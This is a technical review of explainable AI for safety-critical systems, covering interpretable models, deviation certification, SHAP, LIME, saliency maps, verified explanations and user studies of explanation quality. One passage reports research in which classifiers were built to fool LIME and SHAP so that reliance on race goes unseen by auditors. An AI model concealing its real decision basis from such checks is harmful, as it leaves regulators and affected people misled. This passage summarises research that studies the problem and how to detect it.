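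London's warning about false confidence is harder to answer. A readable model shows associations, not causes, and Caruana and colleagues say that experts have to work out the causes themselves. Doctors caught the asthma rule because it surprised them, and they might have missed a harmful rule that matched their expectations. The project therefore had to explain both the model and the real-world pattern behind the rule. The doctors explained that pattern by pointing out that asthmatic patients went to intensive care.

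*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against every medical AI that lacks explainability. This distinction seems sensible, provided the people who check a system's advice have independent evidence to check it against.

### Is anticipation what counts?

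*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* treats explanation as secondary for another reason. When a delivery robot fails to deliver a parcel, the paper considers explaining the failure afterwards less important than having been able to anticipate it. Forecasts are also easier to check than explanations, because testers can compare them with what happens. A language model can imitate a human explanation without giving the real reasons for its output.

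For a regulator deciding whether to approve a system, this ordering is right. The account of the Tempe crash, though excellent, came after a woman had died. But a forecast needs a basis, and in this framework the basis is often an assessor trained on past test results. Suppose a hospital had trained an assessor on the pneumonia model's results. The model's forecasts for asthmatic patients matched the records, so the assessor would have learned to rate the model as reliable for these patients, even though using it would endanger them.

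The framework lets an assessor account for the user and the setting, including whether a hospital will act on the advice. The assessor could learn the danger if the test results came from hospitals with different admission policies, but somebody would first have to suspect that the policy mattered and collect those results. An explanation helps in advance by suggesting which conditions to vary.

The two approaches can also check each other. Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement that an explanation be testable by observation applies here. The explanation "the model treats asthma as protective" implies that adding asthma to an otherwise identical patient's record will lower the predicted risk, which anyone with access to the model can test.

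### Measuring how far a model strays

The asthma rule came to light because somebody happened to find it odd. Wei and colleagues look for a more systematic way to find places where a model behaves unexpectedly. They compare it with a reference model that people already trust, and search for the input on which the two differ most:

$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{C}} \; D\big(f(x),\, f_0(x)\big)$$

- $f$ is the new model and $f_0$ is the reference.
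- $x$ is one input, such as a patient's record.
- $D$ measures the gap between the two outputs, for example the difference between two predicted probabilities.
- $\mathcal{C}$, the certification set, contains every input that the model might conceivably receive.

The reference could be an established score such as CHADS₂, a readable model that experts have checked, or an earlier version that a regulator has approved. The certification set includes very unlikely but possible inputs, such as a body temperature of 27°C. Their rarity does not affect the result, whereas an average over test cases would give them almost no weight.

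Whether anyone can find the maximum depends on the form of the model. A decision tree sorts inputs into a limited number of groups, called leaves, and gives every input in a leaf the same output. If the new model is a tree with 20 leaves and the reference is a tree with eight, at most 160 pairs of leaves need comparing. The largest difference in output between two leaves that share a possible input is the exact maximum, even if there are infinitely many possible inputs.

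Additive models allow a different shortcut. If the score is a sum of separate curves and each input can vary independently, the highest total comes from choosing the highest point on each curve:

$$\max_{x} \sum_{j=1}^{d} f_j(x_j) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \max_{x_j} f_j(x_j)$$

An additive ventilator model with 25 inputs, each with ten possible values, would have $10^{25}$ possible patients, but its highest and lowest totals could be found by checking only 250 points on its curves. One of these two extremes gives the largest gap from a constant reference. If the reference is a tree, the calculation is repeated for each leaf. Terms for pairs of inputs, like those in the pneumonia model, complicate this because the value of each input can no longer be chosen separately.

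With a black box, an assessor can only try inputs and look at the outputs. A dangerous output might lie between two inputs that the assessor tried, so any guarantee has to assume something about how abruptly the outputs can change. Wei and colleagues use a known result for such searches. After $q$ trials, the remaining distance from the true maximum is at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{\ln q}{q}\right)^{\frac{1}{v+2}}$$

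where $v$ is larger when more of the input space looks almost as bad as the worst point. If $v$ is 0, halving this limit takes roughly four times as many trials. If $v$ is 23, it takes more than 30 million times as many. Wei and colleagues derive a tighter limit when both models consist of a few known pieces within which the output changes smoothly, as they assume interpretable models do.

Wei and colleagues tried the method on American mortgage records, with a decision tree as the trusted reference and an additive model as its possible replacement. The additive model's estimates of the chance of approval most exceeded the tree's for applicants whose debts were very high relative to their income. The tree gave these applicants a low chance, but the additive model gave a lot of weight to their requests for preapproval. An expert might well prefer the tree's estimate. The additive model's estimates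 fell furthest below the tree's in a leaf where the tree gave every applicant a 65% chance. The additive model distinguished between stronger and weaker applicants in that group, so an expert might prefer it there. Wei and colleagues therefore treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate, not as proof of danger.

A small deviation from the reference model is reassuring only if the reference is trustworthy. The logistic regression of the 1990s had also learned that asthma lowers risk. If the hospital had used it as the reference without correcting it, a neural network with the same fault might have deviated very little from it on asthmatic patients. The certification set can also miss problems, because it covers only the model's inputs. If a hospital changes its admission policy but patients' records look the same as before, the maximum deviation will not change.

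The method also shows that a model can be easy to check even if people can't readily understand it. The algorithm needs a mathematical structure that it can divide into manageable parts, which interpretable models usually have. It can compare two trees with thousands of leaves that nobody would read. Wei and colleagues could also calculate limits on the deviation of random forests, which are not usually considered interpretable. In one experiment on income data, the upper limit fell as the forest grew. People still need to be able to read the result, since someone has to decide whether a preapproval request should outweigh heavy debts.

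The main gap is neural networks, for which Wei and colleagues offer only the black-box search and leave more specialised methods to future work. They also leave open how post-hoc explanations could help, and warn that relying on them is dangerous because an unusual input may look harmless in the explanation and still make the model behave disastrously.

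## How do post-hoc explanations work, and do they describe the model truly?

Engineers who use an opaque network usually explain it with a post-hoc method, despite the danger Wei and colleagues describe. Most of these methods compute Shapley values, fit a local surrogate model, draw a saliency map or search for a counterfactual. Each gives narrow information about one output, and people are mistaken when they read it as a description of how the model behaves in general.

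### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, treats a model's inputs as the team and the model's output as the winnings.

Suppose a hospital monitor uses two warning signs, A and B, to estimate the risk that a patient will stop breathing. It sounds an alarm when the estimate exceeds 0.4. Two models could do this job:

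| Signs present | Output of Model 1 | Output of Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A only | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B only | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A doctor wants to know how much each sign contributed to the output of 0.80 for a patient with both. SHAP adds the signs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds. In Model 1, A adds 0.20 if it comes first (from 0.10 to 0.30) and 0.60 if it comes after B (from 0.20 to 0.80), so its score is 0.40. B adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes after A, so its score is 0.30. The two scores sum to 0.70, the difference between the outputs with both signs and with neither.

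In Model 2, A adds 0.40 in either order and B adds 0.30, so the scores are identical to those of Model 1. But if the next patient has only sign A, Model 1 outputs 0.30 and raises no alarm, while Model 2 outputs 0.50 and raises one. A doctor who had seen only the scores could not tell which would happen. Attributions divide up one output and do not determine how the model behaves on other inputs. The averaging has hidden an interaction in Model 1, where the two signs raise the risk far more together than separately.

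With $d$ inputs, the score of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\Big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\Big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a set of inputs already present, and $v(S)$ is the output when only those are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

A model with 25 inputs, such as the ventilator model, has about 33.5 million combinations of present and absent inputs, so software usually tries only a sample of them. A network needs a number for every input, so SHAP replaces the absent ones with values from a reference group, called the baseline. The scores depend on which group is chosen. A blood pressure that scores high against a baseline of healthy adults may score near zero against one of other intensive care patients.

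### Local surrogate models

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) looks for the simple weighted sum that best imitates the model close to one input. It works in four steps:

1. Make many copies of the input with some values changed at random.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum to the model's outputs and report the weights as scores.

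Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, write the last step as

$$\hat{\phi} = \arg\min_{\phi} \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big[f(z) - \phi^{T} z\big]^2$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ the original input, $z$ a changed copy, $\pi_x(z)$ the weight of that copy and $\phi$ the list of scores. KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, uses the same formula with different weights. A copy that keeps $k$ of the $d$ inputs gets a weight of $(d-1)/\big[\binom{d}{k}k(d-k)\big]$, which makes the fitted scores equal the Shapley values once the software has tried every combination.

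If we fit a weighted sum to the four rows of the table, counting each row equally, A again gets 0.4 and B gets 0.3 in both models. However, the sum matches every output of Model 2 exactly and misses every output of Model 1 by 0.1. A doctor who saw this error next to the scores would at least know that the scores for Model 1 left something out.

Because LIME changes the copies at random, two runs on the same input can give different scores. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* gives an example in which the scores from 100 copies contradicted those from 2,000. It proposes attaching an interval of uncertainty to each score and estimating how many more copies would narrow the interval to a chosen width. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many copies. But more copies do not make the model any more like a weighted sum, so the 0.1 error for Model 1 would remain regardless of how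 many were used.

### Saliency maps

People usually explain an image classifier, which has thousands of inputs, with a heat map. The basic version computes the gradient, $\partial S/\partial x$, which measures how fast the class score $S$ changes when each pixel changes slightly. A backward pass through the network, like the one used in training, computes this for all pixels at once.

The gradient can be close to zero for an object that matters a great deal. If a classifier is already certain that a picture shows a truck, a tiny change to any one pixel makes no difference. Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline picture $b$, often a black image, and adding up the gradients as the real picture $x$ gradually fades in. The score of pixel $j$ is

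$$(x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 g_j\big((1-t)\,b + t\,x\big)\,dt$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient for that pixel and $t$ runs from 0 (only the baseline) to 1 (the full picture). Like Shapley values, these scores sum to the difference between the output for the picture and the output for the baseline. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the picture. Grad-CAM takes its gradients at a late layer of the network and highlights broad regions instead of pixels. Guided backpropagation drops the negative values on the way back, which gives a sharper picture.

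### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual method searches for the input closest to the original that gets a different decision, and reports what changed. For the patient with both signs, removing either would stop Model 1's alarm. In Model 2, removing A would stop the alarm, but removing B would leave the output at 0.50 and the alarm on. Counterfactuals therefore distinguish the two models where Shapley values do not.

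Counterfactual explanations give only the smallest change that would have altered the model's output, and another change just as small might have had the same effect. They also describe the model, not the patient. If a ventilator model would have advised extubation at a lower oxygen setting, turning down the oxygen would not make the patient ready to breathe alone.

### Maps that survive the loss of the model

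An explanation of what a network has learned should change when someone destroys that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests. In the first, they replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the new maps with the originals. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the false labels. Such a network has learned nothing about the real connection between images and labels, so it does no better than chance on new images.

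The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. In the first test, the maps from guided backpropagation, and from a combination of it with Grad-CAM, stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers randomised. An edge detector, which draws the outlines in a picture without using any network, produced strikingly similar images. With Integrated Gradients, once the top layers were random, the ranking of pixels by their signed scores had almost no correlation with the original ranking. Yet a viewer could still see the photographed bird in the map, and might have mistaken the map for a real explanation.

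Later work has qualified these 2018 results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. When a picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the check. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, of the methods it tried, all those that leave the gradients unmodified respond to random weights. Researchers still use the original check. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer type of image classifier.

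Failing the check is good evidence against a method, at least for that task, but passing is weak evidence in its favour. A program that turned the network's weights into a meaningless pattern of dots would also pass, because different weights would give different dots.

### Methods that disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) compared six explanation methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, on the same predictions. It used four datasets, two of personal records, one of news sentences and one of photographs. For the news classifier, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of their 11 highest-ranked words. For photographs, the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001, while LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored larger patches of the picture, had a correlation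 of 0.90.

The researchers interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered such disagreements in their work. In 86% of the responses to a separate survey about how to resolve them, respondents either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no answer.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. For example, a model's risk estimate might rise with the oxygen setting up to 60% and stay flat above that. For a patient at 70%, the gradient is zero, because a slightly different setting would not change the estimate. But the Shapley value may be large, because the estimate is much higher than for a patient on ordinary air. Whether the oxygen setting affects the estimate depends on how big a change the doctor has in mind.

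Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for its output for a method to find. They applied four explanation methods to the same 12-input model and the same person's record, and got four different explanations. This disagreement matters most when the people giving and receiving an explanation have opposing interests. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, can choose the method that suits it. Bordt and colleagues regard debugging, and to some degree medical diagnosis, as cooperative settings. Approval of a safety-critical system seems to fall in between, since its makers want it to be safe but also want permission to sell it.

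*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a way for developers to control, during training, how much explanation methods disagree about a model. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement between methods is poor evidence that they are right. SHAP and the equally weighted version of LIME agree perfectly about Models 1 and 2, but neither method's scores show which model will sound the alarm.

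Makers who want to hide a model's bias can also build the model to mislead the explanation method. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that decided mostly or entirely by race. On two crime datasets, LIME still gave the top score to a harmless input in every test case, and SHAP did so in at least 84% of cases. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated part of this work and found combinations of LIME and SHAP that detect such bias substantially better. A regulator would still be unwise to accept an explanation that shows no bias as proof that the model is unbiased.

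### An impossibility theorem

Models 1 and 2 might be an unlucky pair. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such pairs exist for every input and for almost any question about nearby behaviour. They imagine a user who sees only the attribution and has to decide between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises when a certain input rises, or that it falls. The theorem has four conditions:

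- The method is complete, which means that the scores sum to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline.
- The method is linear. If the model is just a sum of separate curves, one for each input, then the score of each input depends only on its own curve.
- The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The model could be any of a rich class of functions, including ones that behave in a chosen way near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition.

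SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Under these conditions, every rule for deciding from the scores satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, so it reaches this limit.

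The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with a single input. Suppose a model estimates a risk of 0.2 at the baseline sedation level of 0 and 0.6 at the patient's level of 5. Any complete method has to give sedation a score of 0.4, the difference between the two estimates. In one network, the estimate may rise steadily from 0.2 to 0.6. In another, it may rise to 0.9 at level 4 and be falling at level 5. Slightly lighter sedation would lower the first network's estimate and raise the second's, but the score is 0.4 for both.

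The theorem concerns the worst case, so the scores might be more informative for networks trained in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five datasets of records and three of images, with ten networks for each dataset. They changed one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range and recorded how the output changed. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the change about as well as guessing. Simple gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the record datasets. No method did well on images, but there each input was a single pixel, which rarely affects the output much.

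Despite the theorem, all these methods describe the model correctly if it is a weighted sum, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. The user can also always try the changed inputs on the model itself. For example, one query to each model is enough to show what Models 1 and 2 do with A alone.

Testing a model by querying it directly takes far more queries when many inputs can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a model whose output can change no faster than its inputs do, and ask whether altering an input by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. For one input, a random try detects this sensitivity at least 40% of the time, so five tries give more than a 90% chance of finding it. For ten inputs at once, the chance per try falls to about $0.4^{10}$, or one in 9,500, and the user needs roughly 20,000 tries. By the same arithmetic, 25 inputs would take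 about 20 billion. A network whose output can change faster would require more tries.

Queries also require someone to think of the question first. In the pneumonia project, nobody thought to test the effect of asthma until the readable rule appeared. A post-hoc explanation can also raise suspicions to test, even if it is often wrong. For example, the horse classifier's heat map pointed the researchers to the source tag, which they could then test directly.

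### The dispute over interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She reasoned that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would itself be the model, making the black box unnecessary, and that any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also objected that a saliency map shows which parts of an input a network uses but not how it uses them. She argued that interpretable models need not be less accurate when the inputs are meaningful facts such as age or blood pressure, and the pneumonia results support this.

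Rudin's argument about perfect matches does not rule out an explanation that is much simpler than a model and still exactly right about a limited range of inputs. Many networks are piecewise linear, and within one piece the gradient describes the network completely. But the gradient does not show where the piece ends, so users do not know when to stop trusting it.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply to Rudin and other critics that doctors' explanations do not reproduce what happened in their brains either, yet we still rely on those explanations. They cite experiments in which explanations helped clinicians decide when to overrule a model. They see the black-box problem as several problems, and post-hoc explanations as one tool to use alongside information about a model's reliability, training data and known weaknesses.

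The comparison with doctors is helpful but incomplete. Bordt and colleagues note that people trust experts partly because they can question them over many years, and that experts who give false explanations lose that trust. A saliency map has no reputation at stake, so users would have to get the same assurance by testing the method repeatedly on the model in question.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues for using these methods in scientific research. Scientists often learn from simplified models that are not strictly true, and an explanation of a network can likewise suggest a hypothesis about nature that an experiment can then test. If the experiment supports the hypothesis, it hardly matters whether the network really used the pattern the explanation described.

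This defence does not work as well for safety, where we need to know how the network itself works. Suppose a heat map highlights the wheels of military trucks, but the target-recognition system really identifies the trucks by their radio aerials. Military trucks do have distinctive wheels, so a researcher might learn something true about trucks from the map. But the television crew would still be in danger, because the system would still be looking for aerials. Oh's insistence on checking explanations against evidence is still useful for safety, provided the evidence is about the model's behaviour.

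Rudin's position is therefore strongest for models that use named facts about a patient, and weaker for X-rays and camera images. Bordt and colleagues add the political point that anyone who deploys a black box has some discretion over how to explain it, so a society that refuses to allow this discretion for a particular use has to forbid black boxes for that use.

### Explanations with a proof

A logic-based explanation addresses the gradient's weakness by stating a range and proving that the explanation holds throughout it. It names a set of inputs that is sufficient for the output, meaning that if those inputs keep their values, the decision stays the same however the other inputs vary within the range. Researchers call this an abductive explanation.

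For the patient with both warning signs, sign A is enough to trigger Model 2's alarm, because the output exceeds 0.4 with or without B. For Model 1, the explanation has to include both signs. A doctor who read these explanations would know that Model 2 will also sound the alarm for a patient with A alone.

*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes the usual way to find such a set. The software starts with every input fixed, then releases one and checks whether any permitted values of the released inputs could change the decision. If not, it leaves that input free; otherwise, it fixes the input again. It repeats this for each input in turn. The resulting set is called minimal because releasing any input still in it would break the guarantee, although testing the inputs in a different order might have produced a smaller set.

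A program called a verifier answers each of these questions by proving that no permitted change alters the decision or by finding one that does. This step takes the most computation. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that the questions are NP-complete, which means that no known method answers all of them quickly as networks grow. The paper explains a simplified version of the network, built so that any set of inputs sufficient for the simplified version is also sufficient for the original, though the set may be larger than necessary.

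Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, speed up the search by releasing many inputs at once. They calculate an upper limit on the combined effect of the whole group, because testing each input separately would miss cases where two inputs are irrelevant alone but change the decision together. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, their method took 34 seconds per image on average and its explanations included 114 of the 784 pixels, compared with 57 seconds and 160 pixels for an earlier method. They also produced what they believe are the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a deeper type of network, on small colour photographs.

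*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports results on the largest networks so far. One of them has about 17 million weights and 230,000 units whose behaviour the verifier has to analyse. With the standard method, an explanation for one handwritten digit took about four hours and included 452 pixels on average. The verifier timed out on every one of these pixels without showing that it mattered, and the method keeps a pixel when the result is inconclusive.

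De Palma and colleagues propose an alternative that reports the doubt by sorting pixels into those that the verifier has proved irrelevant, those for which it has found a change that alters the decision, and those it could not resolve. For the same network, this took 74 minutes per digit, and the average explanation contained 207 pixels of the second kind and 249 unresolved ones. These averages come from only three images, and the network's developers had trained it to be easy to verify. These methods are far from able to handle language models with billions of weights.

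The proof also holds only within the stated range. The digit experiments in *FAME* let each free pixel change by at most 5% of the full brightness scale, which covers faint noise but not a different vehicle or a fall of snow. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* lets free inputs take any permitted value, which gives a much stronger guarantee but is harder to compute. If someone could do this for the target-recognition system and found that the pixels showing the aerial were enough for the label "military truck", they would have proved that the system has a dangerous fault.

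Researchers have begun to apply proofs to more readable models and to older kinds of explanation. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) concerns provable explanations for neural additive models, which use small neural networks to draw curves like those in the pneumonia model. It cites *Verified SHAP* (2026), which gives provable bounds on a neural network's exact Shapley values. These bounds remove the error from sampling combinations, but they would not help the doctor with the breathing monitor, because Models 1 and 2 have the same exact Shapley values.

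## Do explanations help people predict what a system will do?

The breathing monitor is an invented example, and explanations might help people more with real models. Researchers have tested this by asking people to predict what a model will do, with and without explanations.

### How the experiments work

In a simulatability experiment, participants study some of a model's inputs and outputs, and some participants also see explanations. Everyone then predicts the model's output on other inputs. If the people who saw explanations predict more accurately, the explanations helped.

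Two versions of the prediction task are common. In forward simulation, participants predict the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and sometimes an explanation, then predict what the model will do after a stated change, such as a lower oxygen setting for the same patient. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) reverses the counterfactual task, so participants must find a change that gives a different output.

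An explanation can give away the answer in a prediction test. LIME, for example, reports a predicted probability along with its scores, so anyone who saw it during the test would answer correctly without learning anything about the model. People would also get a perfect score if they saw a heat map that was red for "wolf" and blue for "husky". Experimenters therefore usually hide the explanations during the test, or show only those for the original inputs. They also test people on new cases, because participants could otherwise repeat outputs they remembered.

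Participants can also succeed by ignoring the model. If a classifier that labels animals as wolves or huskies is right 95% of the time, a person who can tell them apart will predict about 95% of its outputs just by naming the animal. Careful experimenters choose test cases so that the model is wrong in half of them. When there are two possible answers, this strategy then does no better than guessing. The choice also makes the test more relevant to safety, since participants have to foresee the model's mistakes.

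### Early results

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations helped 32 students predict the outputs of two neural networks. The students had all taken a course in computer science or statistics. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to classify people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The students predicted the networks' outputs before and after seeing one of five kinds of explanation.

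Participants predicted the income model's output with 71% accuracy at first, and LIME raised this by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20). For film reviews, they began at 63%, and no method clearly helped. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, the only clear gain was 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation, from a method that shows a similar example from the training data. Each gain was the only significant result among ten comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result about 40% of the time, so both findings needed repeating.

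One of their examples shows that an explanation can be accurate without helping people predict what the model will do. The model rated a review positive, and the explanation was that the word "bittersweet" was enough for that rating. When "bittersweet" was changed to "teary" and some other words were also replaced, the rating became negative. The explanation covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it gave no information about how the model would rate a review without that word.

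Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied models simple enough to need no separate explanation. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in New York with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about the apartment, and only some participants saw the weights. In the first two experiments, participants also guessed the model's estimate before seeing it.

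People who saw the weights of the two-fact model guessed its predictions best. They only had to remember that the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The test statistics from the first experiment imply that they had a large advantage over the other groups, roughly 0.9 standard deviations. People who saw all eight weights guessed worst, even worse than people who saw no weights.

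In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online to predict the outputs of image classifiers. Participants studied five pictures at a time, with or without heat maps, and then predicted the output for seven new pictures shown without maps. They did this three times. The table shows accuracy in the last round for people who studied without maps and for those who studied with the heat-map method that helped most overall.

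| Task | No heat map | Most helpful heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9% | 84.1% (Grad-CAM) |
| Leaves from two plant families | 78.6% | 86.3% (SmoothGrad) |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 58.8% | No method helped significantly |

The husky classifier had learned to use the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. A heat map over the snow made this easy to see, as a map over a radio aerial would for the military trucks. The foxes were harder because the two species look alike. Colin and colleagues' explanation resembles Rudin's objection to saliency maps. A viewer may learn that the ears matter without learning whether the classifier prefers them long, pointed or pale. In support of this, maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

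As a control, some participants saw maps that had nothing to do with the classifier. They did slightly worse than people without maps on two tasks and slightly better on the leaf task. These differences are too small to establish Colin and colleagues' conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none.

### Experiments from 2026

Colin and colleagues also found that standard measures of faithfulness did not predict which heat maps would help people. But the methods they compared differed in appearance as well as faithfulness. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolated faithfulness by inventing both the data and the classifier. Its 200 participants saw wavy lines, each with a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) hidden among similar bumps. A heat map marked where to look. Its position was unrelated to the class, so it could stay on screen during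 the test without giving away the answer.

The researchers varied how much the highlighted region overlapped the hidden feature. Average accuracy was 69% at 100% overlap, 62.5% at 85%, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. It is unclear whether reducing the overlap from 100% to 85% made a real difference, but at 70% most of the benefit was gone.

Even with perfect heat maps, some people predicted very well while others barely beat guessing, and only 14 of 51 could describe the pattern afterwards. The task was artificial. Every group saw heat maps, so the experiment does not measure how much they help compared with having none. The results suggest that heat maps must be faithful to help, but that faithfulness alone is not enough.

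*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of a model's house price estimates with 236 participants. Some saw feature scores, some saw an ordinary counterfactual, and others saw ranges, for example that the predicted price would have passed a certain level with a floor area between 120 and 140 square metres. While the model's estimate was on screen, people who saw ranges judged the true price more accurately than those without explanations. But when participants had to predict the model's estimate for new houses, no kind of explanation made a significant difference.

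Röber and colleagues treat the better price judgements as evidence that people understood the model better. But people could also have made better judgements by staying closer to an estimate they could see, so the prediction test is stronger evidence of understanding.

Other researchers have replaced the human participants with language models, which is much cheaper. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can make correct predictions without using the explanations, so a correct prediction does not show that an explanation was useful. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested both language models and people. Explanations improved the language models' predictions by an average of 15 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model, but people's by only two points on a smaller set of questions.

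So far, explanations have helped most when they pointed to something people could recognise and apply to the next case, such as snow in the background or the number of bathrooms. They have helped less with text and with images that look alike. The evidence comes mainly from students and online workers, and a radiologist might know what to look for in a highlighted region when a layperson would not.

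### Feeling able to predict

In Hong and Roth's experiment, 28 volunteers predicted how OpenAI's GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no questions. After they read GPT-4's explanations of its earlier answers, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700.

*Perceived System Predictability* introduces a scale for measuring how well people feel they can predict a system, separately from how accurate their predictions are. People rate their agreement, from 1 to 7, with six statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." The researchers tested the scale on 200 people, using a program that rated restaurant reviews by adding up scores for individual words. The program made predictable mistakes, such as rating "Wasn't good" as positive. Participants saw 20 examples and then predicted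 its ratings of new reviews.

Some participants saw the importance of each word as a heat map and others as a bar chart. The two displays contained the same information, but people with heat maps felt more able to predict the program. The type of display had no detectable effect on their accuracy. The researchers added random noise to the word scores shown to other participants, who predicted less accurately but felt no less able to predict. Each group had only 25 people, so the experiment could have missed small effects.

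Across all participants, the correlation between feeling able to predict the program and predicting it correctly was only 0.05. In a statistical model that accounted for trust and other factors, people who felt more able to predict the program did somewhat better, while those who trusted it more did worse. People's confidence in their predictions is therefore somewhat informative, but it can't replace testing whether those predictions are correct.

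In an earlier experiment with coloured shapes, people's ratings did reflect differences in how predictable the system was. The researchers suspect that people reading restaurant reviews mistook their own opinion of a review for knowledge of the program. If so, clinicians could make the same mistake, because they also have opinions about the cases a model assesses.

People's satisfaction with an explanation is also a poor guide to whether it helps them predict what a system will do. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better after explanations they rated highly. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings matched their accuracy only when the heat maps were fully correct, so the ratings were least useful when the explanations were wrong. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that explanations from a language model increased people's sense of understanding an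 AI system and their trust in it. A manufacturer could truthfully cite such results in a safety case, but the results would not show that operators could anticipate a failure.

### Persuasive explanations

A plausible explanation can make people accept a wrong output because it changes what they check. Suppose the target-recognition system labels the television van a military truck and highlights its heavy wheels. An operator may check whether the wheels look military, find that they do, and accept the label without checking the rest of the van.

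An average can hide the effect. Suppose a diagnostic model is right for 90 patients out of 100. Without explanations, doctors accept 70 of the correct diagnoses and 4 of the 10 wrong ones. With persuasive explanations, they accept 85 correct diagnoses and 8 wrong ones. They may well make better decisions overall, because they reject 15 fewer correct diagnoses, but they miss twice as many of the model's errors. A safety case needs to report separately how often people accept correct outputs and how often they accept wrong ones.

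Hatherley and colleagues cite experiments with mixed results on whether explanations help people judge when to rely on an AI. Senoner and colleagues found in 2024 that heat maps made radiologists 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than with the AI's output alone. The radiologists became more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues also found that explanations sometimes reduced over-reliance. But Vered and colleagues found that explanations did not reduce people's uncritical acceptance of AI advice and sometimes increased it. Eiband and colleagues found that explanations that gave no real reason could produce similar levels of trust to real ones.

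Relying more on a model can be a good choice. In Röber and colleagues' experiment, people who saw ranges were more likely to let the model estimate the price, which was generally sensible because people made larger errors on their own.

The apartment experiments show that an explanation can also make errors harder to notice, even if it persuades no one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see the model's weights could have spotted this, but they corrected the price less than people who could not see them. The difference was small, about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second.

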